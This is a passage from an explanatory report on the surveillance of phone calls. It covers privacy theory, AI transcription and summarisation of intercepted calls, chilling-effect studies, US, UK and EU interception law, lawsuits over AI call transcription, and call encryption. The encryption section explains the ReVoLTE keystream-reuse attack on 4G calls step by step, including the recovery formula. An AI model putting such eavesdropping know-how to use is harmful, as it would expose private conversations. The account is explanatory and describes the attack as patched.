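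Mainz and Uhrenfeldt claim only that their case gives a reason to accept the control account, which other reasons might outweigh. Lundgren has since answered their case with a counterexample. Lundgren also notes that intuitions in favor of control are arguably stronger about the right to privacy than about privacy itself. That may explain part of the disagreement, since someone can think that Jones kept his privacy even though Smith violated Jones's right to it.

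### The same call deleted, stored and summarised

Suppose an agency copies the call in which the caller arranges to meet her friend at the north gate. The accounts give these verdicts:

| What happens to the call | Posner | Access account | Control account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software transcribes it, then deletes everything unread | No loss | No loss | A violation, though a brief one |
| The agency stores it and nobody plays or reads it | No loss so far | No loss so far, but harm to her security | A violation |
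| A language model summarises it and an official reads the summary | Loss | Loss | A violation |

Posner's argument is strongest for a deleted call, provided the deletion is complete. If the system keeps a topic score or a voice profile, it still holds a smaller record. The caller also has to trust that the software would have deleted the call whatever she said, and most monitoring software would not have. Joho the Blog's *Perfect Eavesdropping* discusses a case by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which a computer scans people's messages and alerts investigators, who then decide what to do. On the access account, people whose messages trigger no alert are no worse off. But their messages have still been searched, and whether that stays harmless depends on what the operator later adds to the list of triggers.

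The longer a call is stored, the greater the risk to the caller, and better software adds to that risk. If there is a 2% chance each year that an official with a grudge, a thief or a new government opens the archive, the risk is about 0.17% over a month and 33% over 20 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why a short retention period provides much of the protection that people usually expect from rules about access.

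Posner's argument has become least convincing when applied to summarised calls. In *AI and Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go, whom they talk to and what they buy, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago, but spying still needed human listeners. Schneier argued that generative AI would remove that need. An official could then trace how conversations about a subject had changed over time, or identify people's confidants by finding out whom they tell secrets to.

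Posner's reassurance depended on the same shortage of listeners. In 2005 an officer had to read a conversation to learn much from it. Now, without opening the call, an officer can read a language model's two-line summary saying that the caller is short of money and will meet her brother on Tuesday. It makes no difference whether the model is sentient, because a sentient official reads the summary. The Israeli army's work on language models for intercepted calls has since borne out much of what Schneier's essay predicted.

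The access account has an odd result when the summary is wrong. Suppose the recogniser adds "bring the gun" and the official reads it. The caller has lost no privacy in those words, since she never said them, but the police may come to her door. She can be harmed anyway, like the diary's owner facing a blackmailer who has read nothing. She then needs a right to have someone listen to the audio.

Some systems could also act without a human reader, for instance by refusing a travel permit to anyone whose calls score above a threshold. Posner's later essay *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* (2008) gives a reason to count this as a privacy harm. It separates the pure wish to keep something from strangers' eyes, like embarrassment about nudity, from the instrumental wish to keep it from people who might use it against you. A machine can't embarrass a caller by listening, but it can be the means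 of using her words against her. Posner's earlier argument, that nobody's privacy suffers if no mind learns anything, therefore deals only with embarrassment.

### Evidence that surveillance chills speech

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. The best-known measurement is Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared how often people opened Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when the press began publishing Edward Snowden's documents. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, Penney chose terrorism-related articles using a US Department of Homeland Security keyword list and tracked their views over 32 months around the first leak.

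Views of sensitive Wikipedia articles dropped at once, and the longer trend changed too. Common Dreams (2016) put the drop at 20%, and The Washington Times (2016) at nearly 30%. The figures probably differ because one compares average views before and after June, while the other measures the sudden drop in a fitted trend line. The Standard reports that views of presumably safer articles, about American security forces, fell much less, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is a less likely cause. It also mentions earlier research that found a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms.

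The timing is the main weakness. Bombers attacked the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and if the attack sent people to articles about bombs and terrorism that spring, traffic to them would have dropped somewhat by summer anyway. Page counts can't show who stayed away or whether they read the same facts elsewhere. They also measure encyclopedia reading, which is very different from talking to a friend.

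Penney later surveyed people about what would make them censor themselves. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) reports that personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance had more effect than statutes. Survey answers show what people expect they would do, which is weaker evidence than what they actually do. The 2025 paper also builds a mathematical model in which people weigh their wish to dissent against the chance of detection, the authority's tolerance and the severity of punishment. Under perfect surveillance, the model predicts that bold people will defy the authority and the rest will censor themselves, regardless of how strongly they disagree with it. Cheap transcription raises the chance of detection towards that extreme, though the model's predictions are not measurements of behaviour.

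For phone calls the evidence is thin and mostly self-reported:

- In October 2013 the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed 520 American writers, and 24% said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone or email conversations. PEN campaigns against surveillance, and worried members may have been likelier to reply.
- In 2008 the pollster Forsa asked about 1,000 Germans about a new law that made carriers store call metadata for six months. About half said they would avoid phoning or emailing a drug counsellor, psychotherapist or marriage counsellor because of it. Opponents of the law commissioned the poll, and the law did not cover what people said.
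- *I, Robot?* (2025) is a first-person study of an AI speech aid that logged what its user said as text. In the first two weeks the user increasingly avoided words and phrases that would normally come freely, even in late-night talks with a close friend.

The speech-aid study most closely resembles the situation of a transcribed call, because a written log of ordinary talk caused the change. But its only subject was also studying the effect.

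A better test would use a prison phone company that announces and introduces transcription at some jails months before others. Researchers could compare the number and length of calls at the two groups of jails without reading any transcripts. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

Surveillance has a chilling effect on people who believe they are being monitored, whether or not anyone is listening. Macnish makes this point with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison in which inmates can't see whether the guard is watching and so behave as if he always is. It follows that the NSA's programmes chilled very few people while they were secret. Hiding a system can therefore reduce this effect, but it also leaves the people being monitored with no chance to object, which is usually worse.

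### Confidential calls and the other speaker

Some conversations happen only because the speakers trust that nobody else will hear them. In 2013 the Associated Press (AP) learned that the US Justice Department had secretly obtained records for more than 20 of its phone lines. The AP's president, Gary Pruitt, said that some government employees who used to talk to its reporters regularly would no longer do so by phone. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, collecting metadata alone was enough to change how these people used the phone.

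Transcripts would make a journalist's source easier to find. Call metadata lets an investigator list the officials who rang a newspaper. If the calls were also transcribed and searchable, the investigator could search for an unusual phrase from a leaked document and find every caller who used it, including an official who never rang a journalist but told a cousin who did.

Clients who suspect that someone is listening may withhold facts that their lawyers need. American prisons usually exempt calls to lawyers from recording, typically by keeping a list of lawyers' numbers, but this fails when a lawyer calls from a new mobile number. In 2015 a hacker gave journalists records of more than 70 million calls handled by Securus, a prison phone company, and the journalists counted at least 14,000 recorded conversations between inmates and lawyers. Securus said it had found no evidence that anyone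 had recorded such calls without the speakers' knowledge and consent. Software could recognise and delete legal conversations, but it would have to transcribe them first, so lawyers would need to be able to check that they had been deleted.

Monitoring a call also captures the person on the other end. If police monitor 100 suspects who each talk to 40 people, they collect the speech of up to 4,000 others. A prisoner's mother who hears that the call is being recorded can either accept that or not talk to her son. She has agreed to the recording only in a weak sense, and hardly to a voice profile that could match her to other calls for years. A caller whose friend turns on an app that transcribes both of them hasn't agreed even to the recording. One speaker's consent should therefore count for little when someone wants to use the other's words.

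Speakers of a dialect that the recogniser handles badly face more false transcripts. They also get less help from software meant to protect them, because a fraud warning that depends on a transcript will miss more scams. An operator should measure false and missed alerts separately for each language and dialect, rather than rely on a low average error rate. To correct the transcript, a prisoner accused because of a misheard sentence needs the recording and someone who speaks the dialect.

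### The case for monitoring

The best argument for automatic monitoring is that it could protect people who are in danger now. If a young man unknown to any agency tells a friend by phone that he will attack a station tomorrow, only bulk interception would pick up the call. After an attack, stored calls can identify accomplices within hours, while witnesses may take weeks. Prosecutors may also want these calls, as in the case against Mahmoud al-Muhtadi.

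Fraud is more common and hurts more people. Americans over 60 reported losing nearly $5 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, and many such frauds depend on a persuasive caller. The victim is deceived during the call and would welcome an interruption.

Automatic monitoring can also reduce how much private conversation other people hear. If police tap the phone of a suspect who talks for an hour a day, officers hear 30 hours of conversation in a month, including her mother's diagnosis and her quarrels with her son. If software passes on only the 20 minutes about the robbery, the officers never hear the rest, so they can't gossip about it or tell others whose voices they recognised.

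Simmons argues in *Why 2007 Is Not Like 1984* (2007) that new technologies have mostly enhanced privacy over the past 150 years, and that many invasive police tools are simply a response to this. Conspirators once had to meet where a detective could follow them, but the telephone let them plan from home. William Simon, writing in Boston Review, doubts that the pressure of being watched by others is always bad, and thinks American individualism makes any social influence look suspect. Almost everyone would welcome the chilling effect of recording prisoners' calls if it stopped a prisoner from threatening a witness.

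The point about human listeners is right for an existing wiretap, and police who already have a lawful tap should probably use software this way. It doesn't apply to bulk interception, because without the software nobody would have listened to most of those calls. Even on the favourable assumptions in the earlier example, reviewers replay 45 hours of wrongly flagged calls a day. That is as much private talk as they would hear by tapping 45 people who each spoke for an hour, and none of the speakers would be a suspect.

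Urgency is a good reason to search for a particular threat for a limited time, but a poor reason to keep a permanent archive. The operators have not published figures showing a reasonable chance of success. Monitoring software also tends to be put to new uses. The Alabama jail bought its software to improve safety, then used it to search calls for praise of the building.

The argument for monitoring calls to protect people from fraud is strong partly because the monitoring can be so limited. The person being protected can agree to it and switch it off, and the software can run on their phone and store nothing. The other speaker hasn't agreed, but a genuine caller loses almost no privacy if the audio is deleted seconds later. A state can support such tools to reduce fraud without collecting anyone's calls.

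Simmons wrote before any state could afford to transcribe a whole country's calls, and his argument now counts partly against bulk monitoring. Someone planning a serious crime can switch to an end-to-end encrypted app for free, and has good reason to. The remaining calls on ordinary lines come increasingly from people who are careless, old, or without smartphones, and from those who have never thought they had anything to hide.

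## Checking what the law allows

The legality of monitoring doesn't always match the harm it does. A Californian who secretly records a call with her plumber may be breaking the law, while an agency that records a whole foreign country's calls may be within its own country's rules. To assess a particular system, a lawyer would ask who obtained the audio, whose call it was, where the speakers were, and what authority or consent the listener had. Automatic transcription also makes it more important to ask whether processing a call by machine counts as interception if nobody listens, and what limits apply to the recording afterwards.

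### Can software intercept a call?

The US Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intercept other people's calls without authority. It defines interception as "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication with a device, and does not require anyone to listen. In *Sanders v. Robert Bosch* (1994), a company's "voice logger" had recorded certain phone lines around the clock, and a federal appeals court held that recording alone counted as interception. Posner's claim that a machine cannot invade privacy therefore has little support in the statute.

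The Wiretap Act protects calls much less once someone has a recording. In *United States v. Turk* (1976), police seized a cassette on which one man had recorded his phone call with another, and a federal appeals court held that playing it was not a new interception. By the same reasoning, a company that lawfully recorded its calls in 2015 does not intercept them again when it runs a 2026 speech recogniser on the recordings.

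The most important exception is consent. Under federal law, one party to a call may record it, or let someone else record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Prisons therefore announce that they are recording, and courts generally treat inmates who keep talking as having consented. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent before anyone records a private call.

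To intercept calls without consent, police need an order from a judge, who must find probable cause. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and officers must minimise their interception of irrelevant conversations. Traditionally, an officer did this by switching off the speaker when a call was irrelevant, such as a chat with the suspect's mother. Speech recognition software transcribes these calls too, and the Act does not address software transcripts that nobody opens.

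### Section 702 after its repeal

American intelligence agencies follow other rules, which depend on where the target is and where the agency collects the call. Under Executive Order 12333, an agency can collect foreigners' calls abroad without a court's approval. To spy on someone inside the United States, it needs an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covered foreigners abroad whose communications passed through American companies. The court approved general procedures for this collection for a year at a time and did not consider individual targets.

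Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but surveillance under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing orders, and the directives that compel companies to help, remain valid until their own expiry dates. The court had renewed the programme on 17 March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Until then, companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse to cooperate. Each year the programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners abroad, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and the government credits it with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

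If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target starting in March, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They would struggle to do this for hundreds of thousands of people. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

Supporters of Section 702 want to renew it before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year. Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Reformers' long-standing goals include a warrant requirement, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment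 Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

Congress is debating without the most relevant document, the March court ruling, which is still secret. A senator says the court "found major compliance problems". *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued for the ruling on 24 November, arguing that the legal deadline for releasing it passed on 13 September.

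### When a search is not a query

Section 702 did not allow agencies to target Americans, but an American's conversations with a foreign target end up in the database. Much of the protection for Americans therefore comes from the rules on searching it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the usual test. Before running a query, an analyst needs a foreign-intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written justification based on facts.

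Courts disagree about whether an agency needs a warrant to search lawfully collected communications for information about an American. A federal district court in New York held that it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The surveillance court has consistently held that it does not, because other procedures already protect Americans and the government's interest in national security outweighs the remaining intrusion on their privacy. The agencies follow the surveillance court's view because that court approves their procedures.

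In 2023 the surveillance court approved NSA rules under which "processing" does not count as a query. Processing includes converting data into intelligible form and any machine-initiated action to "identify, curate, label, or organize" it. An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect or uses it for intelligence analysis without human involvement. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that mines data as it arrives but returns no results until an analyst submits a query.

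These definitions seem to allow the NSA to transcribe the call about meeting at the north gate, label it "arranging a meeting" and add it to an index without any justification specific to that call. The exemption ends once the software shows the transcript to an analyst or draws up a list of suspects by itself. The court thus accepts part of Posner's argument, since it regards sorting by machine as a small intrusion, but it rejects the idea that only reading by a human counts as an intrusion.

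Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules that protect Americans whose calls are in this database, because a model can draw together thousands of documents. Under the query rules, special restrictions apply when an analyst searches for an American's phone number. If the analyst instead asks a model "Who has been arranging to meet at the north gate?", the question names nobody, but the answer may name an American. The agency might count this as one query, although a person would have needed hundreds to find the answer.

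The minimisation rules require agencies to delete irrelevant information about Americans when they discover it, but when software has done the reading, there may be nobody to discover it. A summary can also preserve a detail from a call after the agency has deleted the call itself.

The government does not seem to have published a reply to Patel, but its existing position contains parts of one. The NSA's rules define a query as the use of terms to retrieve content. A prompt that makes a model fetch calls fits that definition, so the analyst would have to justify it like any other search. *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies (ODNI), says that a query about an American finds only that person's conversations with a foreign target, or conversations in which a target mentions them. In 2026 the government's privacy oversight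 board, the PCLOB, found that the agencies had kept a high rate of compliance in choosing targets, and that the NSA and CIA made relatively few queries about Americans.

That reply deals with the prompt but not with the model's answer, which is the stronger part of Patel's case. A low number of queries is reassuring only if each query exposes about as much as it used to. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* goes further and warns that prompts could escape the logging required of queries. Whether they do depends on how classified systems work. The campaign group cites press reports that the AI company Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the surveillance act, so the question is practical. A rule requiring logs of every prompt and every document the model read would let overseers answer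 it.

A related dispute concerns models trained on personal data. Feldman notes in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that an agency that acquired a commercial model could arguably count as having "collected" all the personal data in its training set, and would then owe the duties that go with collection. The intelligence agencies issued interim guidance on this question in 2024. For speech, it would arise if an agency bought a recogniser that a prison phone company had trained on inmates' calls.

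### European limits on bulk interception

On 25 May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe, decided two cases about bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, campaigners and journalists challenged the British programmes that Snowden had exposed. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a public-interest law firm challenged Swedish signals intelligence. The Court held that states may intercept in bulk, but that the right to private life applies from the moment of interception and that interference with it grows at each stage of the process. Storing someone's data interferes with that right even if nobody uses the data.

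The Court did not discuss speech recognition. The right-hand column below is therefore an inference from its reasoning.

| Stage | Main safeguards | Where transcription fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interception and first storage | A body independent of the government authorises the operation in advance | Software transcribes every call before anyone has chosen one |
| Automatic selection | The request for authorisation names the types of search term; officials approve any term tied to a person beforehand | Topic lists and prompts do the selecting |
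| Examination by analysts | Analysts record why the search is necessary; journalists' material has extra protection | An analyst may read a summary without opening the call |
| Keeping and sharing | Time limits, deletion, conditions for sharing, independent supervision and review | Transcripts, summaries and voice profiles need deletion dates as well as the audio |

The Court regarded the first stage as fairly mild if the agency discards most communications at once. Transcription weakens that reasoning because the system extracts the content of every call at the stage with the fewest questions about individuals. An agency is also likelier to keep a transcript for years than a recording, although a state could rightly reply that, at first, a transcript nobody has searched is no more revealing than a recording nobody has played.

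Prompts fit the second stage badly. The British warrants in the case did not even list the categories of search terms, which the Court counted as one of three fundamental defects. An agency could meet the requirement to list categories by authorising ones such as "weapons smuggling", but a system that accepts any question in ordinary language has no fixed categories to authorise unless its operators restrict it.

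The other two British defects were that a minister, not an independent body, authorised the interception, and that officials could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior approval. Sweden had independent authorisation, but it lacked a clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data, did not require officials to weigh people's privacy before sharing material with foreign partners, and offered no effective review afterwards. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who partly dissented in the British case, thought the majority was far too permissive in accepting bulk interception at all.

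In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the Court held that people living abroad can also bring complaints about British interception. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it ruled against Russia's requirement that messaging services store everyone's communications and help to decrypt them. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then, so the ruling gives Russian callers little protection.

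### The United Kingdom

Parliament had already replaced the law that the Court condemned. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a bulk interception warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The warrant's main purpose must be to collect communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive, so it cannot authorise transcribing all domestic calls in Britain. Calls between two people in Britain can still be collected incidentally, but analysts need a further warrant to pick out the content of calls by someone they know to be in Britain.

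Under British law, someone intercepts a call by making its content available to a person other than the sender or intended recipient. This includes recording the call so that a person can hear it later. The definition also covers messages stored in the phone system, such as voicemail. Using a system that transcribed a call and kept the text for an official would therefore count as interception, even if the official never read it. It would be easier to argue that a program did not intercept a call if it deleted everything before anyone could see it.

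People who suspect that British agencies have monitored them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without proof. This matters because people whose calls an agency transcribes almost never find out.

### Data-protection and AI law in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means". A company that transcribes a call is processing personal data even if no employee reads the text. The company needs a legal basis, must tell the speakers what it is doing, and may keep the data only as long as its purpose requires. Voice profiles get stricter protection when a company uses them to identify people.

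Another EU law, the ePrivacy directive, requires states to prohibit listening to, tapping or storing communications without the consent of the users concerned. Proposals to scan messages on phones need an exception to this rule.

The GDPR does not cover activities outside EU law, chiefly national security, but this exemption is narrower than governments have claimed. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in cases brought by Privacy International and the French group La Quadrature du Net, that EU law applies when a state orders carriers to retain or hand over data, even for national security. If an agency taps a cable itself, without imposing duties on a carrier, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights limit it. A separate directive, with its own safeguards, covers police work.

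The EU's AI Act does not regulate an intelligence agency's transcription of calls, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, including the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not score how angry its staff sound. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text alone, so a manager may be able to get a similar score from a transcript.

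### Suits over AI that transcribes customer calls

American law gives private companies few general duties of this kind, so callers have turned to old wiretapping laws. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967, forbids outsiders from learning the contents of a call in transit without the consent of everyone on the call. It lets a caller claim $5,000 for each violation without proving any loss. A firm that lost a class action over 10,000 calls could owe $50 million.

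The main case is *Ambriz v. Google*. Customers who called companies such as Verizon first spoke to a virtual agent that ran on Google's software. According to *Google's Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*, the complaint alleged that the software stayed on the line after transferring them to a person, transcribing the conversation and suggesting answers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in June 2024 because California exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google had been helping Verizon run its service. The plaintiffs amended the complaint, and the court let it proceed in February 2025.

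The *Ambriz* case depended on whether Google was an outsider to the calls. A company may record its own calls with a tape recorder without anyone accusing the recorder's maker of eavesdropping, and Google called its software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder". Some courts accept this argument if the vendor only serves its client, and treat the vendor as an extension of the client. Others ask whether the vendor is able to use the conversation for its own benefit, even if it never does. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the *Ambriz* court chose this "capability test". The court found it enough that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls itself.

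The capability test suits callers, who have no way to find out what a vendor does with their voices. Its weakness is its breadth. Almost any cloud service that receives audio could in principle train a recogniser on it, so the test might turn ordinary outsourcing into wiretapping. Judges have so far applied it mostly to cases where the plaintiffs also allege actual reuse:

- In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025), a customer rang Domino's to order pizza and reached another company's AI assistant. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) reports that the court relied on the assistant's capability and on the claim that its maker used calls "to improve its own product".
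- In *Valencia v. Invoca* (November 2025), the software spotted phrases, detected sentiment and gave the client searchable transcripts. The court adopted the capability test and also found the claims of actual use sufficient.

These rulings came on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the rulings do not establish that any of the companies reused a call.

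Companies have also won, as in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), where a woman sued over calls to a dental clinic that the phone provider RingCentral had transcribed and summarised. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that the plaintiff relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business. Since RingCentral sold an "AI-powered" phone service, the Illinois court found that transcription was part of that business. Oddly, under this reasoning, a phone company is safer the more central transcription is to what it sells. Claims under California law remain open, since a state law can be stricter.

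The federal appeals court for the western states may also have made these suits harder to bring. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (August 2025), it held that a woman could not sue in federal court over Microsoft software that recorded her movements on a shopping website, because she had not shown a concrete enough injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) sees this as a threat to the capability test. But listening to a private phone conversation is much closer than recording mouse movements to the kind of intrusion that courts have long recognised. The Illinois judge found that secret listening counted as an injury, even though the plaintiff lost on other grounds.

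The most recent decision, *Guerra v. Papa John's* on 23 June 2026, favoured the pizza chain and its call-centre contractor. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) says it "fundamentally shifted the defense landscape", though the law firm was writing for companies that face such suits. The decision came from a single federal trial court and does not bind the others, and courts have not clearly settled on either the capability test or its rival.

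Newer lawsuits concern recordings of doctor's visits. Patients in two California cases say AI note-taking tools recorded them without permission and then wrote in their files that they had consented. If they are right, the software produced false evidence of consent, and consent decides whether the recordings were legal.

### One call, three recordings

Suppose a woman in California calls a tour company in Berlin, and the clerk says, "Meet the guide at the north gate at nine." Suppose also that the NSA, the tour company and the woman all record the call and transcribe it automatically.

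| Who records | What makes it lawful | Limits on keeping and searching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA, through an American provider | Until March 2027, the Section 702 order, if the clerk is a foreigner abroad and a reasonable source of foreign intelligence | Minimisation rules; a written reason to search for the woman's number, and a warrant if the New York court is right |
| Tour company, with an AI vendor | Consent of both speakers, and a legal basis under the GDPR | Deletion once the purpose is met; a contract that limits what the vendor does with the audio |
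| The woman, with a note-taking app | Her own consent under federal law; the clerk's as well under Californian law | Few, if she keeps the recording to herself |

The NSA doesn't need a judge's approval to monitor the clerk, and when it records his side of the call, it also records the woman's. If the agency recorded the call in Germany without an American company's help, Executive Order 12333 would apply, and the expiry of Section 702 would make no difference.

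The tour company has to satisfy two legal systems. The GDPR protects the woman, even though she is outside the EU, because the company is in it. Californian law can also apply to the company. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied it to a brokerage whose staff in Georgia recorded calls with Californians. If the vendor keeps the audio to improve its recogniser, the woman has a claim like the one in *Ambriz*. The EU bans the company from using software to judge from the clerk's voice whether he is angry, because he is a worker, but the ban does not cover analysis of the woman's voice.

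Of the three, the woman is the most likely to commit a crime without knowing it. California and Germany both make it a crime to record a confidential call without the other person's consent. If the company has announced that it records its calls, she has a good argument in California that the call was not confidential. Otherwise, she can ask the clerk for consent.

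## Protecting speech as it crosses the network

The carriers at each end of an ordinary phone call can decode it, and so can anyone who has broken into their networks. To keep them out, the speakers need encryption whose keys exist only on their own devices.

### What the radio encryption covers

When the caller says "Meet me at the north gate at nine" on a 4G call, her phone compresses the speech and sends it in small packets, usually 50 per second. *Call Me Maybe*, by Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues, describes how the phone encrypts them. A cipher turns a secret key, a packet counter and a number identifying the call's radio channel into a string of random-looking bits called a keystream. The phone then combines each bit of speech with one bit of keystream, writing 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The base station produces the same keystream and repeats the operation to recover the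 speech.

From there the call travels through the carrier's network without that protection. The 4G standard allows an optional further layer of encryption for the voice, either between the phone and the carrier's call system or between the two phones. None of the three European carriers that Rupprecht and colleagues tested had switched it on. A carrier that must be able to hand over calls under a legal order has little reason to offer the phone-to-phone version.

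*Mobile Phones*, a guide by the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that even the radio link is not always safe, because carriers in some countries use obsolete standards or don't turn on encryption at all.

### The ReVoLTE flaw and its repair

A keystream is safe only if the network never uses it twice. In 2020 Rupprecht and colleagues showed that many 4G base stations reused keystreams. If a phone made two calls in quick succession, the base station restarted the packet counter and gave the second call the same channel number, so both calls had the same keystream. They named the resulting attack ReVoLTE, after VoLTE, the standard for 4G calls.

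Suppose four bits of the caller's speech are 1011 and the keystream is 0110. The phone transmits 1101, which an eavesdropper in the same radio cell can record but not read. When she hangs up, he rings her and keeps her talking. He knows what he said in his own call, so if his speech was 0011 and he recorded 0101 on the air, comparing the two gives him the keystream, 0110. Applying it to the first recording gives 1011, her speech. In general,

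$$m = c \oplus c' \oplus m'$$

where *m* is the speech he wants, *c* and *c′* are the two encrypted recordings, *m′* is his own speech, and ⊕ is the bit-by-bit comparison.

The attack worked only if the victim answered the eavesdropper's call within about ten seconds of hanging up, because after that the tested networks dropped the radio connection and made a new key. The eavesdropper could decrypt only as many minutes of the first call as he kept the victim talking on the second. His receiver picked up only the signal going to the victim's phone, so he could hear what was said to her but needed better equipment to hear what she said. In a test on a commercial network, with recorded speech and ten-second calls, the team recovered 89% of the data, and most of the rest was missing because the receiver had lost packets. The equipment cost less than $7,000, and 12 of the 15 base stations the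 team sampled were vulnerable.

The simple fix was for base stations to give each new call a different channel number and change the key before the 32 available numbers run out. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Security gap allows eavesdropping on mobile phone calls* (2020), manufacturers and carriers updated their software, and the team found no further problem when it tested more German cells at random. Vulnerable base stations could still exist elsewhere, and nobody knows whether anyone used the flaw before 2020. Rupprecht and colleagues also recommended making the optional voice encryption mandatory, since this encryption would have stopped the attack even with a repeated keystream.

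### How an end-to-end encrypted call works

The two phones first need a shared key that nobody carrying their messages can work out. They can get one with a method called Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Both start from two public numbers, say 5 and 23. The caller's phone secretly picks 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. Her friend's phone secretly picks 9 and sends 11. Each phone then raises the number it received to its own secret power and again takes the remainder:

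$$11^6 \bmod 23 = 8^9 \bmod 23 = 9$$

Both phones now have the number 9, which never crossed the network. An eavesdropper who saw 5, 23, 8 and 11 could find the secrets here by trying every possibility, but apps use numbers far too large for that to work. A future quantum computer might be able to find the secrets, which would let an agency decrypt calls it is recording now. In 2023, Signal, a free messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, added a second method designed to resist quantum computers.

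Messaging apps use this kind of exchange to protect an ongoing conversation, and within it they set up a new key for each call. The phones discard that key after the call, so someone who seizes a phone next year can't use it to decrypt a call recorded today.

Key agreement doesn't verify who is at the other end. The app company's server normally tells each phone which public key belongs to which contact, so if the company is dishonest or the server is hacked, the server could send its own keys instead. It would then share one key with the caller and another with her friend, and could decrypt the whole call while both phones showed it as encrypted.

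Speakers can check that nobody has substituted a key by confirming that their phones show the same code, which each phone calculates from both people's long-term keys. In Signal and WhatsApp, the code has 60 digits and also appears as a QR code to scan. It is best to compare codes in person, because reading the digits aloud during the call relies on recognising the other person's voice, which software can now imitate well. A changed code usually means that the contact has a new phone, but it is worth asking them before saying anything sensitive.

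During the call, each phone encrypts its audio packets and sends them over the internet, either directly to the other phone or through a relay. Carriers and server operators on the route can see the packets' addresses, timing and size. Some services advertise "encryption" that ends at the company's server, as with a carrier call, so it matters whether the company could decrypt the conversation if ordered to.

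### Voice messages, backups and transcripts

To send a voice message, the app encrypts the whole recording as one file, uploads it to the company's server, and sends the key to the recipient inside an encrypted message. The server stores the file but can't open it. The recipient's phone downloads the file, decrypts it and keeps it.

Cloud backups can undo the protection of end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp encrypts backups end to end only if the user turns this on, and Apple can decrypt the iMessages in a phone's iCloud backup unless the owner has turned on Advanced Data Protection. The sender can't control how the recipient backs up their phone, but can ask them about it or set a timer that deletes messages from both phones, which helps only if it runs out before the next backup.

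Transcription can also undo the protection of end-to-end encryption if the app sends the audio to a server. WhatsApp and Apple's Messages convert voice messages to text on the phone. Telegram does it on its servers, though its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted anyway. In 2019, an older Facebook Messenger feature gave contractors access to users' clips. Even a transcript made on the phone is a new copy, which may end up in the same backup as the audio. The recipient can also play the message to another company's transcription app, whatever the sender's settings are.

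### Encrypted RCS messaging

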